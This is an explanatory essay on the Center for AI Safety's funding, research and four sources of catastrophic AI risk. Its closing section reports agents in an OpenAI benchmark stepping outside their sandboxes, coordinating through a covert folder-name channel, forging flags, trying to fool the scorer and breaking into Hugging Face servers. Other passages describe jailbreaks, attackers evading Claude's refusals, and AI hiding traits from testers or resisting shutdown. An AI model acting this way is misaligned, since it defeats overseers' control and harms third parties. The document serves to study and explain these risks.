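# The Center for AI Safety: its four sources of catastrophic risk and its plan to build a safety field

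## What the Center for AI Safety is and how it expects to reduce risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit organization in San Francisco that works to reduce the risk of large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, the year Hendrycks finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hendrycks still directs it. The Center focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm to vast numbers of people. Existential risk is the most extreme form, a chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction. The Center usually uses the looser term "societal-scale risks" to cover both. It is best known for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors, company heads and other public figures signed in 2023.

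The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a year-end issue of its newsletter, divides the Center's work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research produces tests and training methods, mostly for language models, along with some conceptual work. The featured papers range from a 2021 technique for training image classifiers, which predates the Center, to an April 2026 attempt to measure the "functional wellbeing" of AI systems. Field-building means increasing the number, skill or resources of people who do safety research. The Center's *Work overview* describes this as providing free computing, funding, teaching materials, workshops and competitions. Advocacy became prominent later. The Center launched a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, in 2024. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Center organized a public statement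 against the AI company Anthropic, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading.

### Size and money

Two funders supplied most of the Center's known early money. One was FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center that year, according to a court motion reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* dates the payments to between May and September. On October 25, 2023, FTX's new managers, who were tracing money that had left the company before it failed, asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena. They said the Center had rejected an earlier request.

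It is less clear whether the Center repaid any of the $6.5 million. The FTX estate eventually collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, but that figure is a combined total. The estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest donations were probably not worth pursuing, but $6.5 million was not a small donation.

The other early funder was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In November 2022, the month FTX failed, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,160,000 for the Center's general costs, according to its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. A grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy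 Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists another $4,025,729 in April. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes the last grant, $1,866,559, as about one year of operating support. An exit grant is a final grant meant to give an organization time to find other donors. The four grants total roughly $12.5 million in twelve months.

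The Center found other donors. Its 2024 revenue was $10,235,085, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Revenue*, which takes the figure from the Center's tax return. Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, using the same year's filing, gives total assets of $12.6 million and a base salary of $321,000 for the executive director. The available sources identify only some of the donors that replaced Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings, lists about $2.5 million across 2023 and 2024 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, through which individual donors give. For 2024, it also lists $360,869 from Georgetown University and $333,333 from OpenAI's foundation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety groups, appears to have given about $1 million that year, though Longterm Wiki's *Grant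 to Center for AI Safety* flags that entry as needing attention. Even if all of this money arrived in 2024, it would make up less than half of that year's revenue.

### Training, testing and the work that made Hendrycks's name

Hendrycks is known largely for work that has little to do with catastrophe, and that work is easiest to explain alongside the basics of machine learning.

A machine-learning model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training program sets. To train a language model, the program gives it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the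 direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add a shorter round of training on model answers and human ratings, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Inside the model sit layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice, called ReLU, lets positive totals through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In 2016, while still an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, Hendrycks proposed a smoother curve with Kevin Gimpel. This was the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, or GELU:

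GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. GELU turns a total of 3 into 2.996 and a total of 1 into 0.84. It turns a total of −1 into −0.16, where ReLU would give 0. Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models used GELU, so many researchers have used Hendrycks's function in work unrelated to catastrophic risk.

A model can do well on its training data by memorizing it, so developers test it on questions that they kept out of training. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models built by different teams. In 2020 Hendrycks and six colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, then the leading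 language model, scored about 44%. The next year, a team led by Hendrycks released MATH, a harder benchmark of 12,500 competition mathematics problems. The first models they tested got fewer than one in ten right. For several years developers usually reported an MMLU score when they announced a new model, but leading models have since largely solved both benchmarks.

Hendrycks has also done safety research. The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, the notes to a podcast interview, covers early studies of how easily image classifiers fail, methods for reading and steering a language model's internal activity, and training that makes a model's refusals harder to remove. Hendrycks has named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among the influences that led to this work. Having both safety research and widely used tools to his name matters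 to the Center's plan, because machine-learning researchers have long been wary of talk about AI and extinction and are more likely to listen to it from someone whose tools they already use.

### Hendrycks's outside interests

Hendrycks has held roles at three companies while running the Center. He became safety adviser to the AI developer xAI in 2023, the year Elon Musk founded it (Peters and Roth, *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, July 2023). Time reported that Hendrycks expected Musk's resources to make xAI a top-tier company whatever anyone did, and preferred to advise on safety from inside. Hendrycks reported taking a salary of $1 a year and holding no equity. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's page for a Singapore government conference on AI, still listed the role in April 2025.

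In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. The role paid $12 a year, which Hendrycks described as twelve times what xAI paid, according to Fortune (2024). Scale AI was also the Center's partner on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark of expert knowledge.

The third company, Gray Swan, raised a more ordinary conflict of interest. Hendrycks co-founded the startup, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells protection against them. It became publicly known in mid-2024, while the CAIS Action Fund was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures and audits of the largest AI developers. Opponents of the bill pointed out that Gray Swan might profit from it. In July 2024 Hendrycks gave up his equity and said he would not be paid for any further advice to the company.

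Token pay and the sale of a stake address concerns about personal gain, but they do less to address concerns about affiliation. xAI competes with Anthropic, and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, signed the statement that the Center organized against Anthropic in November 2026. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others who, as Constantin noted, rarely agree with the Center or with each other. That range of signers makes it hard to read the statement as a rival's maneuver. The connection to xAI has no bearing on whether the charges against Anthropic are correct, but readers of the Center's criticism of particular companies would want to know about it.

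### Capability and safety

Capabilities are a model's general abilities, such as answering questions, writing code and planning. Safety concerns how the model uses those abilities, and whether people can misuse them or lose control of them. Two of the Center's own multiple-choice tests show the difference. MMLU covers general knowledge, and developers want a high score. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has 3,668 questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The goal on WMDP is a low score without a drop on MMLU, because a model that scores low on both is weak in general, not safer.

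Safety also calls for a different style of testing, because average performance on typical questions reveals little about the rare inputs that attackers look for. In one competition with cash prizes, according to the Center for AI Safety, it took 20,000 attempts to jailbreak a model (talk it past its refusals) that the Center's researchers had trained with a method called circuit breakers. Typing that many prompts would take one person a long time, but a program that can try thousands an hour would need much less.

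Safety and general capability often rise together. A model that understands instructions better will misunderstand fewer of them, which looks like a gain in safety even though nobody has worked on safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects*, the Center's researchers do not pursue work that makes a model safer only by raising its general capabilities. The Center wants research that improves safety "differentially", meaning relative to capability. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable, so a nonprofit adds little by helping, and a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

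The rule is hard to apply in practice. In 2024 the Center's own researchers argued that most of the field's benchmarks, including many described as measuring safety, track general capability and the amount of computing used in training. They called the presentation of capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Hendrycks's own career illustrates the problem, since his MMLU benchmark became a target for the developers whose pace now worries the Center.

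### The chain of reasoning

A theory of change is the chain of causes by which an organization expects its activities to produce the result it wants. The Center's original theory of change is roughly as follows.

1. **Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the danger has four main sources.** People may use AI deliberately to do harm. Companies and countries may race each other and cut corners. Organizations that build AI may have accidents, as operators of other dangerous technologies have. And an AI system may go rogue, pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend and that they cannot readily correct.

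2. **Too few people work on reducing these risks.** The people and money that go into making models more capable far exceed what goes into making them safe. If that is the bottleneck, a small nonprofit does more good by enlarging the field than by writing all the papers itself.

3. **The people who could fill the gap are already there, and they go where they can make progress.** Machine learning has a large research community. Its members, doctoral students above all, need problems that they can finish in months, with a number at the end that shows whether a new method beat the old one. "Prevent a catastrophe" is nothing like that. "Raise the score on this test of resistance to jailbreaks" is.

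4. **The right tools can therefore move part of that community into safety.** Benchmarks turn a vague worry into a measurable problem. Prizes, courses and workshops draw people in, and free computing lets them do the work once they arrive.

The Center for AI Safety's tools closely match the obstacles to safety research. According to its *Compute Cluster* page, useful safety research often needs cutting-edge models, which are so expensive to run that many researchers outside industry are shut out. The Center responded by building a cluster with 80 Nvidia A100 processors that safety projects can use for free. It also supported an earlier stage of research through SafeBench, a competition that paid researchers to create benchmarks, with three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, for a total of $250,000.

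Even if each step works, the plan could fall short, because safety methods reduce risk only if AI developers adopt them, whether by choice or because governments require it. There are some signs of uptake. By the Center for AI Safety's account, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on HarmBench, its standard test of how well models resist harmful requests, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But developers in a race have reasons to skip any safeguard that takes time or reduces performance, and the Center itself lists that race among the dangers it warns about. Adding safety researchers does not change those incentives, though laws and public pressure might, and the Center's advocacy aims to bring these about.

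## Malicious use and the AI race: the first two sources of risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) explains the Center's four sources of risk at length for a general audience. It sorts them by cause: malicious use is intentional, an AI race is structural, organizational risk is accidental and rogue AI is internal. An AI race is called structural because competition pushes people into choices that none of them wants. The scheme is borrowed from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

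Because the paper sorts risks by cause, the same disaster can fall under any heading. An engineered pandemic might start with a cult that wants one, a government at war that automates its weapons research and accepts the chance of a leak, a laboratory that maintains its equipment badly, or an AI system acting on goals nobody gave it. One cause can also contribute to another. In one of the paper's examples, a company in a race spends less on information security, a thief steals its model, and the model ends up with someone who wants to use it as a weapon.

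### Malicious use

In March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, and it had already tried and failed to make biological weapons work. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could give such a group the skills it lacks.

The Center for AI Safety also argues that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, one is enough to cause the harm, so the least cautious group decides for everyone. That group need not be malicious. A research team might release a biological AI model sincerely believing it will save lives, even though every other team with a similar model has judged the release too risky. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe, and that the groups decide independently. With ten groups,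 the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty groups, it is about 92%. Real groups read each other's reasoning, which should make their mistakes less independent and the true figure lower, but adding groups still raises it.

The paper also covers how many people could carry out an attack, citing an estimate that 30,000 have the talent, training and access to technology needed to create new pathogens. It treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, so if AI assistants multiplied the number by a hundred, the risk would grow a hundredfold.

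I think this is best read as a first approximation, because proportionality holds only if the newcomers are as likely to attack as the people who already have the skills. They could be more likely to, since years of scientific training and employment probably screen out some dangerous people. They could also be less able to, since an AI assistant can explain a technique but can't provide a laboratory. The paper responds to this last point that equipment is also getting easier to obtain. The cost of gene synthesis has halved roughly every 15 months, and benchtop machines may let buyers avoid the screening that synthesis companies do.

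Biology gets the most attention because a pathogen spreads by itself. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection, leaving little time to mount a defense.

### What has happened since 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gave little evidence that AI already helped attackers. It said that chatbots could gather expert knowledge about deadly pathogens and lay it out in steps. It also described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it, and the system proposed 40,000 candidate chemical agents in six hours. But instructions and computer-generated candidates are both a long way from a weapon. In a study published in January 2024, the research institute RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without a chatbot, and found that the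 chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were.

Later tests are meant to measure the practical knowledge that written instructions tend to leave out. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of testing its own model, describes a set of 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Human experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

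Because the human experts scored so low, a model can beat them while getting most of the questions wrong. Outscoring them therefore does not mean it is reliable in the lab, though it can still help a novice who has no virologist to ask if its advice is better than what they had before. The same report covers a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. The experts who took that test answered only subsets of questions tailored to them, so their score is a rough comparison for a model that answers the whole set.

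In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies called this a precaution, and neither said it had shown that a novice could succeed.

The evidence on AI-assisted computer attacks is more direct, because they have already happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got around the model's refusals by breaking the job into innocent-looking pieces and posing as a legitimate security firm.

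This partly supports the 2023 paper's prediction that AI would increase the scale and speed of cyberattacks. It fits less well with the picture of a lone amateur, since the attackers were apparently professionals. The paper also warned that AI would make attacks harder to trace, but this one was easier to trace because the attackers used a model running on Anthropic's computers, where Anthropic could see what they did. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately leaves no such record.

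### Released agents, propaganda and surveillance

An AI agent is a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal. About a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT set the model up as an agent and told it to destroy humanity. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but made no progress toward that goal. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a warning about what people might do with more capable systems.

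The Center for AI Safety lists several groups who might release such an agent, including people who want revenge for losing their jobs to automation, people who come to believe that their chatbot deserves freedom, and technologists who see AI as humanity's rightful successor. It also notes that about 3% of people are psychopaths or sociopaths, but this is weak evidence on its own, since almost none of them attempt mass murder. ChaosGPT seems like better evidence. Somebody gave the instruction within weeks of it becoming possible, and the agent failed because it could not plan far ahead or hack computers. Agents have since become much better at both.

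The culprits in propaganda, censorship and surveillance are usually governments or large companies. AI can write a different false message for each reader and deliver it through a chatbot that the reader already treats as a friend. A government could also build "fact-checking" systems that correct ordinary mistakes accurately but lie about its own abuses. And AI could let a small group watch a whole population without millions of willing officials. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that a regime run largely through AI would have fewer such moments of weakness. If the regime lasted indefinitely, the paper would count it as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

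### Remedies for malicious use

The fear of a permanent dictatorship complicates the remedies. The obvious way to keep AI from terrorists is to let only a few trusted institutions have it and to watch everyone else, and this is also how a government might entrench itself. The paper asks for a balance, with tight controls on the most dangerous abilities and as little monitoring as will do the job. Its specific proposals are:

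- **Biosecurity.** Developers should control access to biological AI models, and should keep dangerous biological knowledge out of general-purpose ones (the WMDP benchmark measures how much remains). Governments should invest in defenses that work whatever the source of an outbreak, such as wastewater monitoring and better protective equipment.
- **Restricted access.** Companies should offer the riskiest abilities only through their own servers and to customers whose identity they have checked. A developer that wants to publish a model for anyone to download should first have to show that it poses minimal risk of catastrophe.
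- **Detection.** Researchers should build anomaly detection, meaning tools that flag unusual behavior, that still works when an attacker is trying to evade it.
- **Legal liability.** Developers of general-purpose AI should pay for harms that more careful development or testing would have averted.

Restricted access is the most important of these measures, and it depends on nearly every capable developer taking part. Otherwise, as explained above, the least cautious developer decides whether access stays restricted. Protective equipment and outbreak monitoring do not depend on developers' cooperation.

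### The military race

Unlike the cases above, an AI race can cause harm even if nobody wants it or accepts it for gain. Hendrycks and colleagues think a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

Militaries have reasons to hand decisions to machines. An autonomous weapon, one that finds and attacks targets without a human decision, does not tire and puts none of its own side's soldiers at risk. That makes wars easier to start, because leaders face less opposition at home when their soldiers aren't dying. As machines speed up the fighting, human commanders become too slow to keep up, and each side has a reason to remove them from decisions before the other does.

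If militaries automate their decisions, an error can spread faster than anyone can correct it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. An automated system might have retaliated. The paper compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. The market recovered quickly, but the damage from a war started in the same way might be permanent.

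*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses a hypothetical military to show why leaders might risk losing control of AI weapons. The military expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the weapons and a 99% chance of losing the war if it does not. The paper suggests that a rational leader might build them, even if losing control meant human extinction. Let *D* be the harm of losing the war and *E* the harm of extinction. Ignoring any remaining chance of defeat, building the weapons looks better when 0.10 × *E* < 0.99 × *D*, or when extinction seems less than about ten times as bad as defeat. For anyone who gives weight to the rest of the world and to future generations, extinction is far more than ten times worse, but a leader who sees defeat as the end of everything that matters may not see much difference. The choice therefore depends less on rationality than on how narrowly leaders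 define harm and whether they believe the 99% estimate.

### The corporate race

Companies face a milder version of the same pressure. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race had begun, and within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. The paper also cites older cases. Ford designed the Pinto in 25 months to compete with imported cars, and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out its 737 Max to keep up with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

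An example with invented numbers shows why both sides of a race might cut safety even though neither gains from it. Two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If both take care or both cut safety, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts safety, it releases sooner and takes 80. Each developer that cuts safety adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each developer 100. The table gives each developer's expected result.

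| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 10, B: 70 |
| **A cuts safety** | A: 70, B: 10 | A: 30, B: 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by cutting safety and 50 by taking care. If B cuts safety, A gets 30 by cutting it too and 10 by taking care. So A does better by cutting safety whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They each end up with 30, when they could have had 50. Their market shares are the same as if both had been careful, but cutting safety has added a 20% chance of disaster.

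The public does even worse. If the disaster would cost everyone else 1,000, their expected loss is 200, twice the value of the whole market. A developer that takes care alone halves the risk but loses 20. A company is in roughly this position when its leader publicly calls for a slowdown, as several did in 2026, while continuing to build.

With these numbers, any fine above 20 for cutting safety would make taking care the better choice for both developers. They would also take care without a fine if each expected to lose more than 300 in a disaster. The strength of the real race therefore depends on how much of the damage the developers expect to bear themselves.

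### Remedies for the race

The fine in this example stands for safety regulation. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to adopt rules that bind all developers equally, and to do so before a disaster, whereas aviation rules have usually followed crashes. They also want companies to document their training data, people to make the important decisions (above all any decision to launch a nuclear weapon), and defenders of computer systems to use more AI.

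No world government can fine countries, so the paper proposes treaties with verification. It also suggests that countries might eventually build advanced AI together, as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. International coordination is the hardest part of the program. The Center's later national-security work relies more on deterrence, including Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals hold back because each can sabotage the other's projects.

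The paper proposes liability as a safeguard against malicious use. Liability would also help with the AI race, but only partly, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to make it pay.

### Does competition select for selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition in the AI race will, over the long run, shape AI systems much as evolution shapes animals. Natural selection does not require genes. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks gives three conditions for it: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems appear to meet all three, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

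Hendrycks worries that harmful traits can help AI agents succeed. He compares an agent whose rule is "never break the law" with one whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law." The second has more options, so it will sometimes get better results, and its owner may never learn why. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of humans, whether or not it has any intentions.

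Evolution sometimes produces kindness, but Hendrycks doubts that the ways it does so would make AI systems kind to people. Animals return favors when they can expect something back, and a far more capable AI system would get little from us. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems would be much more closely related to one another than to humans. Some hope that a more intelligent system would be more moral, but Hendrycks replies that this would require moral truths to exist, to favor humans, and to govern what the system does.

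The mathematics behind this is the Price equation, which does not mention biology. When copies inherit a trait exactly, it reduces to:

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. In another invented case, 10% of AI agents will break rules when they predict they won't be caught, and these agents leave 1.5 copies for every one an honest agent leaves. The rule-breaking agents' share rises to 14% after one round of copying, 46% after five and about 86% after ten.

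If developers and regulators catch and withdraw more than a third of the rule-breakers in each round, the rule-breakers leave fewer copies than the honest agents, and their share shrinks. Whether their share grows or shrinks depends on the sign of the covariance, which Lewontin's conditions do not determine.

### Objections and replies

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a similar complaint soon after the paper came out. It called Hendrycks a serious person but said it was unclear why he found the argument so convincing. Evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and the post asked Hendrycks to build one before drawing such extreme conclusions.

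In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the fullest objection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and gentleness, and have often killed the ones that bit people. Selfishness in the wild comes from *blind* selection, where nobody chooses which animals breed. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes natural selection in the broad sense, but his conclusions follow only if the selection is blind. So far, AI systems are more like domesticated animals, because people decide which ones to build, copy and discard. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since a military could select for aggression.

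Hendrycks had anticipated much of this in an appendix. He argued that developers do choose, but under competition they choose what sells or wins, and a developer that selects against a profitable bad trait may lose to one that does not. On this view, a choice forced by competition is not much different from natural selection. He also argued that a clever system might hide its bad traits during testing, and that people may be unable to withdraw a system once they depend on it. In the example above, few developers would want to catch the rule-breakers, and those who tried would catch fewer of them.

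Boudry and Friederich answer each point. A system that hides its selfishness is already selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. Competition does not always make products more dangerous. Aviation and nuclear power became much safer over the decades because of regulation and, in aviation, because passengers avoid airlines that crash.

The aviation comparison seems to me only partly convincing. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, so customers care about safety. An engineered pandemic or a runaway military system would mostly harm people who never bought the product, and customers have little reason to pay extra to prevent that. For AI, regulation would have to create most of the pressure for safety that passengers helped to create in aviation. Hendrycks would probably agree, since he has cited aviation as a success for regulators, with a 95% fall in US commercial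 aviation fatalities over 20 years.

Some of the disagreement is also about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks counts an AI system as selfish if it merely takes over a job and leaves people unemployed. By that standard, selfish AI is very likely and in some cases already exists. Boudry and Friederich mostly have in mind something very different, a system that resists being switched off, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

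Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's argument would apply if AI systems were to "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. Boudry has since written in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that natural selection is at least a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He finds it a sounder basis for worry than the more popular argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to preserve itself.

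That agreement makes control over copying clearly worth protecting, and Hendrycks's remedies mostly aim to keep humans in charge of which systems spread. He recommends more safety research, including work on an "artificial conscience" that blocks an agent's harmful actions from within and on tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. He opposes giving AI systems legal rights for the next several decades, because people could then no longer freely switch them off.

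He also suggests a "Leviathan," a group of AI systems that band together to restrain any one that misbehaves. He acknowledges that it would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and would be catastrophic if the group turned against people. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate to reduce competition, because each of the other measures makes an AI system slightly less competitive, which gives someone a reason to abandon that measure.

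## Organizational failure and rogue AI: the other two sources

Competition gives organizations a reason to neglect safety. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect disasters even without it, because a well-meaning developer could still cause a catastrophe by accident. They draw their evidence from older industries.

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing everyone on board, at a time when the space race had largely died down. Three months later, a poorly prepared night crew mishandled a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which the Soviet state ran without competitors, and destroyed the reactor. In April 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural mistake at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people.

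Chernobyl is the clearest of these examples of disaster without competitive pressure. The military laboratory operated amid Cold War rivalry, and Hendrycks and colleagues blame the Challenger disaster on a culture that put the pace of launches ahead of safety. Organizations can evidently put themselves under the same kind of pressure that a competitor would.

### Why accidents are normal

The theory behind this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* argues that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a yellow maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the position of some valves, so the operators did not notice that an important valve was closed. The tag would have been trivial by itself, as would the closed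 valve if someone had spotted it.

In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part triggers failures in others before anyone can intervene, as happened among trading programs in the 2010 flash crash. When parts are loosely coupled, one can fail without causing the others to fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues think accidents are harder to prevent in AI than in nuclear power. Engineers have a solid theory of reactors and test the components to extremes, but nobody can fully explain why a large neural network does what it does, so small mistakes can have strange results. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally flipped the sign of a reward while cleaning up their code, and the model they were training to write uplifting text learned overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text. Flaws can also stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any amateur,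 had a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

If some accidents are unavoidable, the sensible aim is to make them rarer and stop them from growing. That depends partly on a safety culture, in which people treat safety as a goal of their work and can report problems without fear of punishment. Safety equipment cannot make up for the lack of one. For example, according to Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, the US Air Force kept the codes that unlocked its long-range missiles set to 00000000 until 1977.

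Some organizations run aircraft carriers and air traffic control for long periods without a catastrophe. They study near misses and expect new kinds of failure. Their record is in slight tension with Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, but the two are compatible if good habits reduce the number and reach of accidents without eliminating them.

To reduce the risk of organizational failure, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI companies hire outsiders to attack their systems, appoint a chief risk officer, have internal auditors report to the board, and release models in stages. They would also require companies to show that a training run is safe before starting it, and want at least 30% of a company's research scientists to work on safety. They warn against safetywashing, which would let a company meet such a target on paper.

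### Why several weak layers can beat a strong one

In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

In a hypothetical example, one excellent safeguard misses 5% of dangerous events, and four mediocre ones miss 30% each. If the mediocre ones fail independently, the chance that all four miss the same event is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%, about a sixth of the excellent safeguard's miss rate.

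Suppose that all four safeguards miss the same 10% of dangerous events, perhaps because all four are AI monitors with similar training. Each still misses 30% overall, so each must miss about 22% of the other events (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3). The chance that all four miss an event becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁴, or 10.2%, about twice the miss rate of the single strong safeguard. A fifth layer with the same blind spot would hardly help, because all five would still miss that 10%. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, since each would still miss 30% of events.

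Repeated attempts can defeat even independent layers of defense. An attacker with a 0.81% chance of success per attempt has about a 56% chance of getting through at least once in a hundred independent tries. This matters more when the attackers are AI agents, because a developer may run thousands at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Rogue AI is the only one of the Center's four sources of risk that is unique to AI, since reactors and viruses do not look for ways around their containment. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues called the technical mechanisms behind it speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models provided much better evidence about those mechanisms.

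OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without permission to use the internet or contact other agents. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it puts on public products. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution.

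Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organization, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to an agent with an impossible task. The agent found that it could create folders on an internal server that supplied software to all the sandboxes, and that other agents could read the folders' names, so it used a folder name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

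Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

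None of this could have raised their scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent found its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

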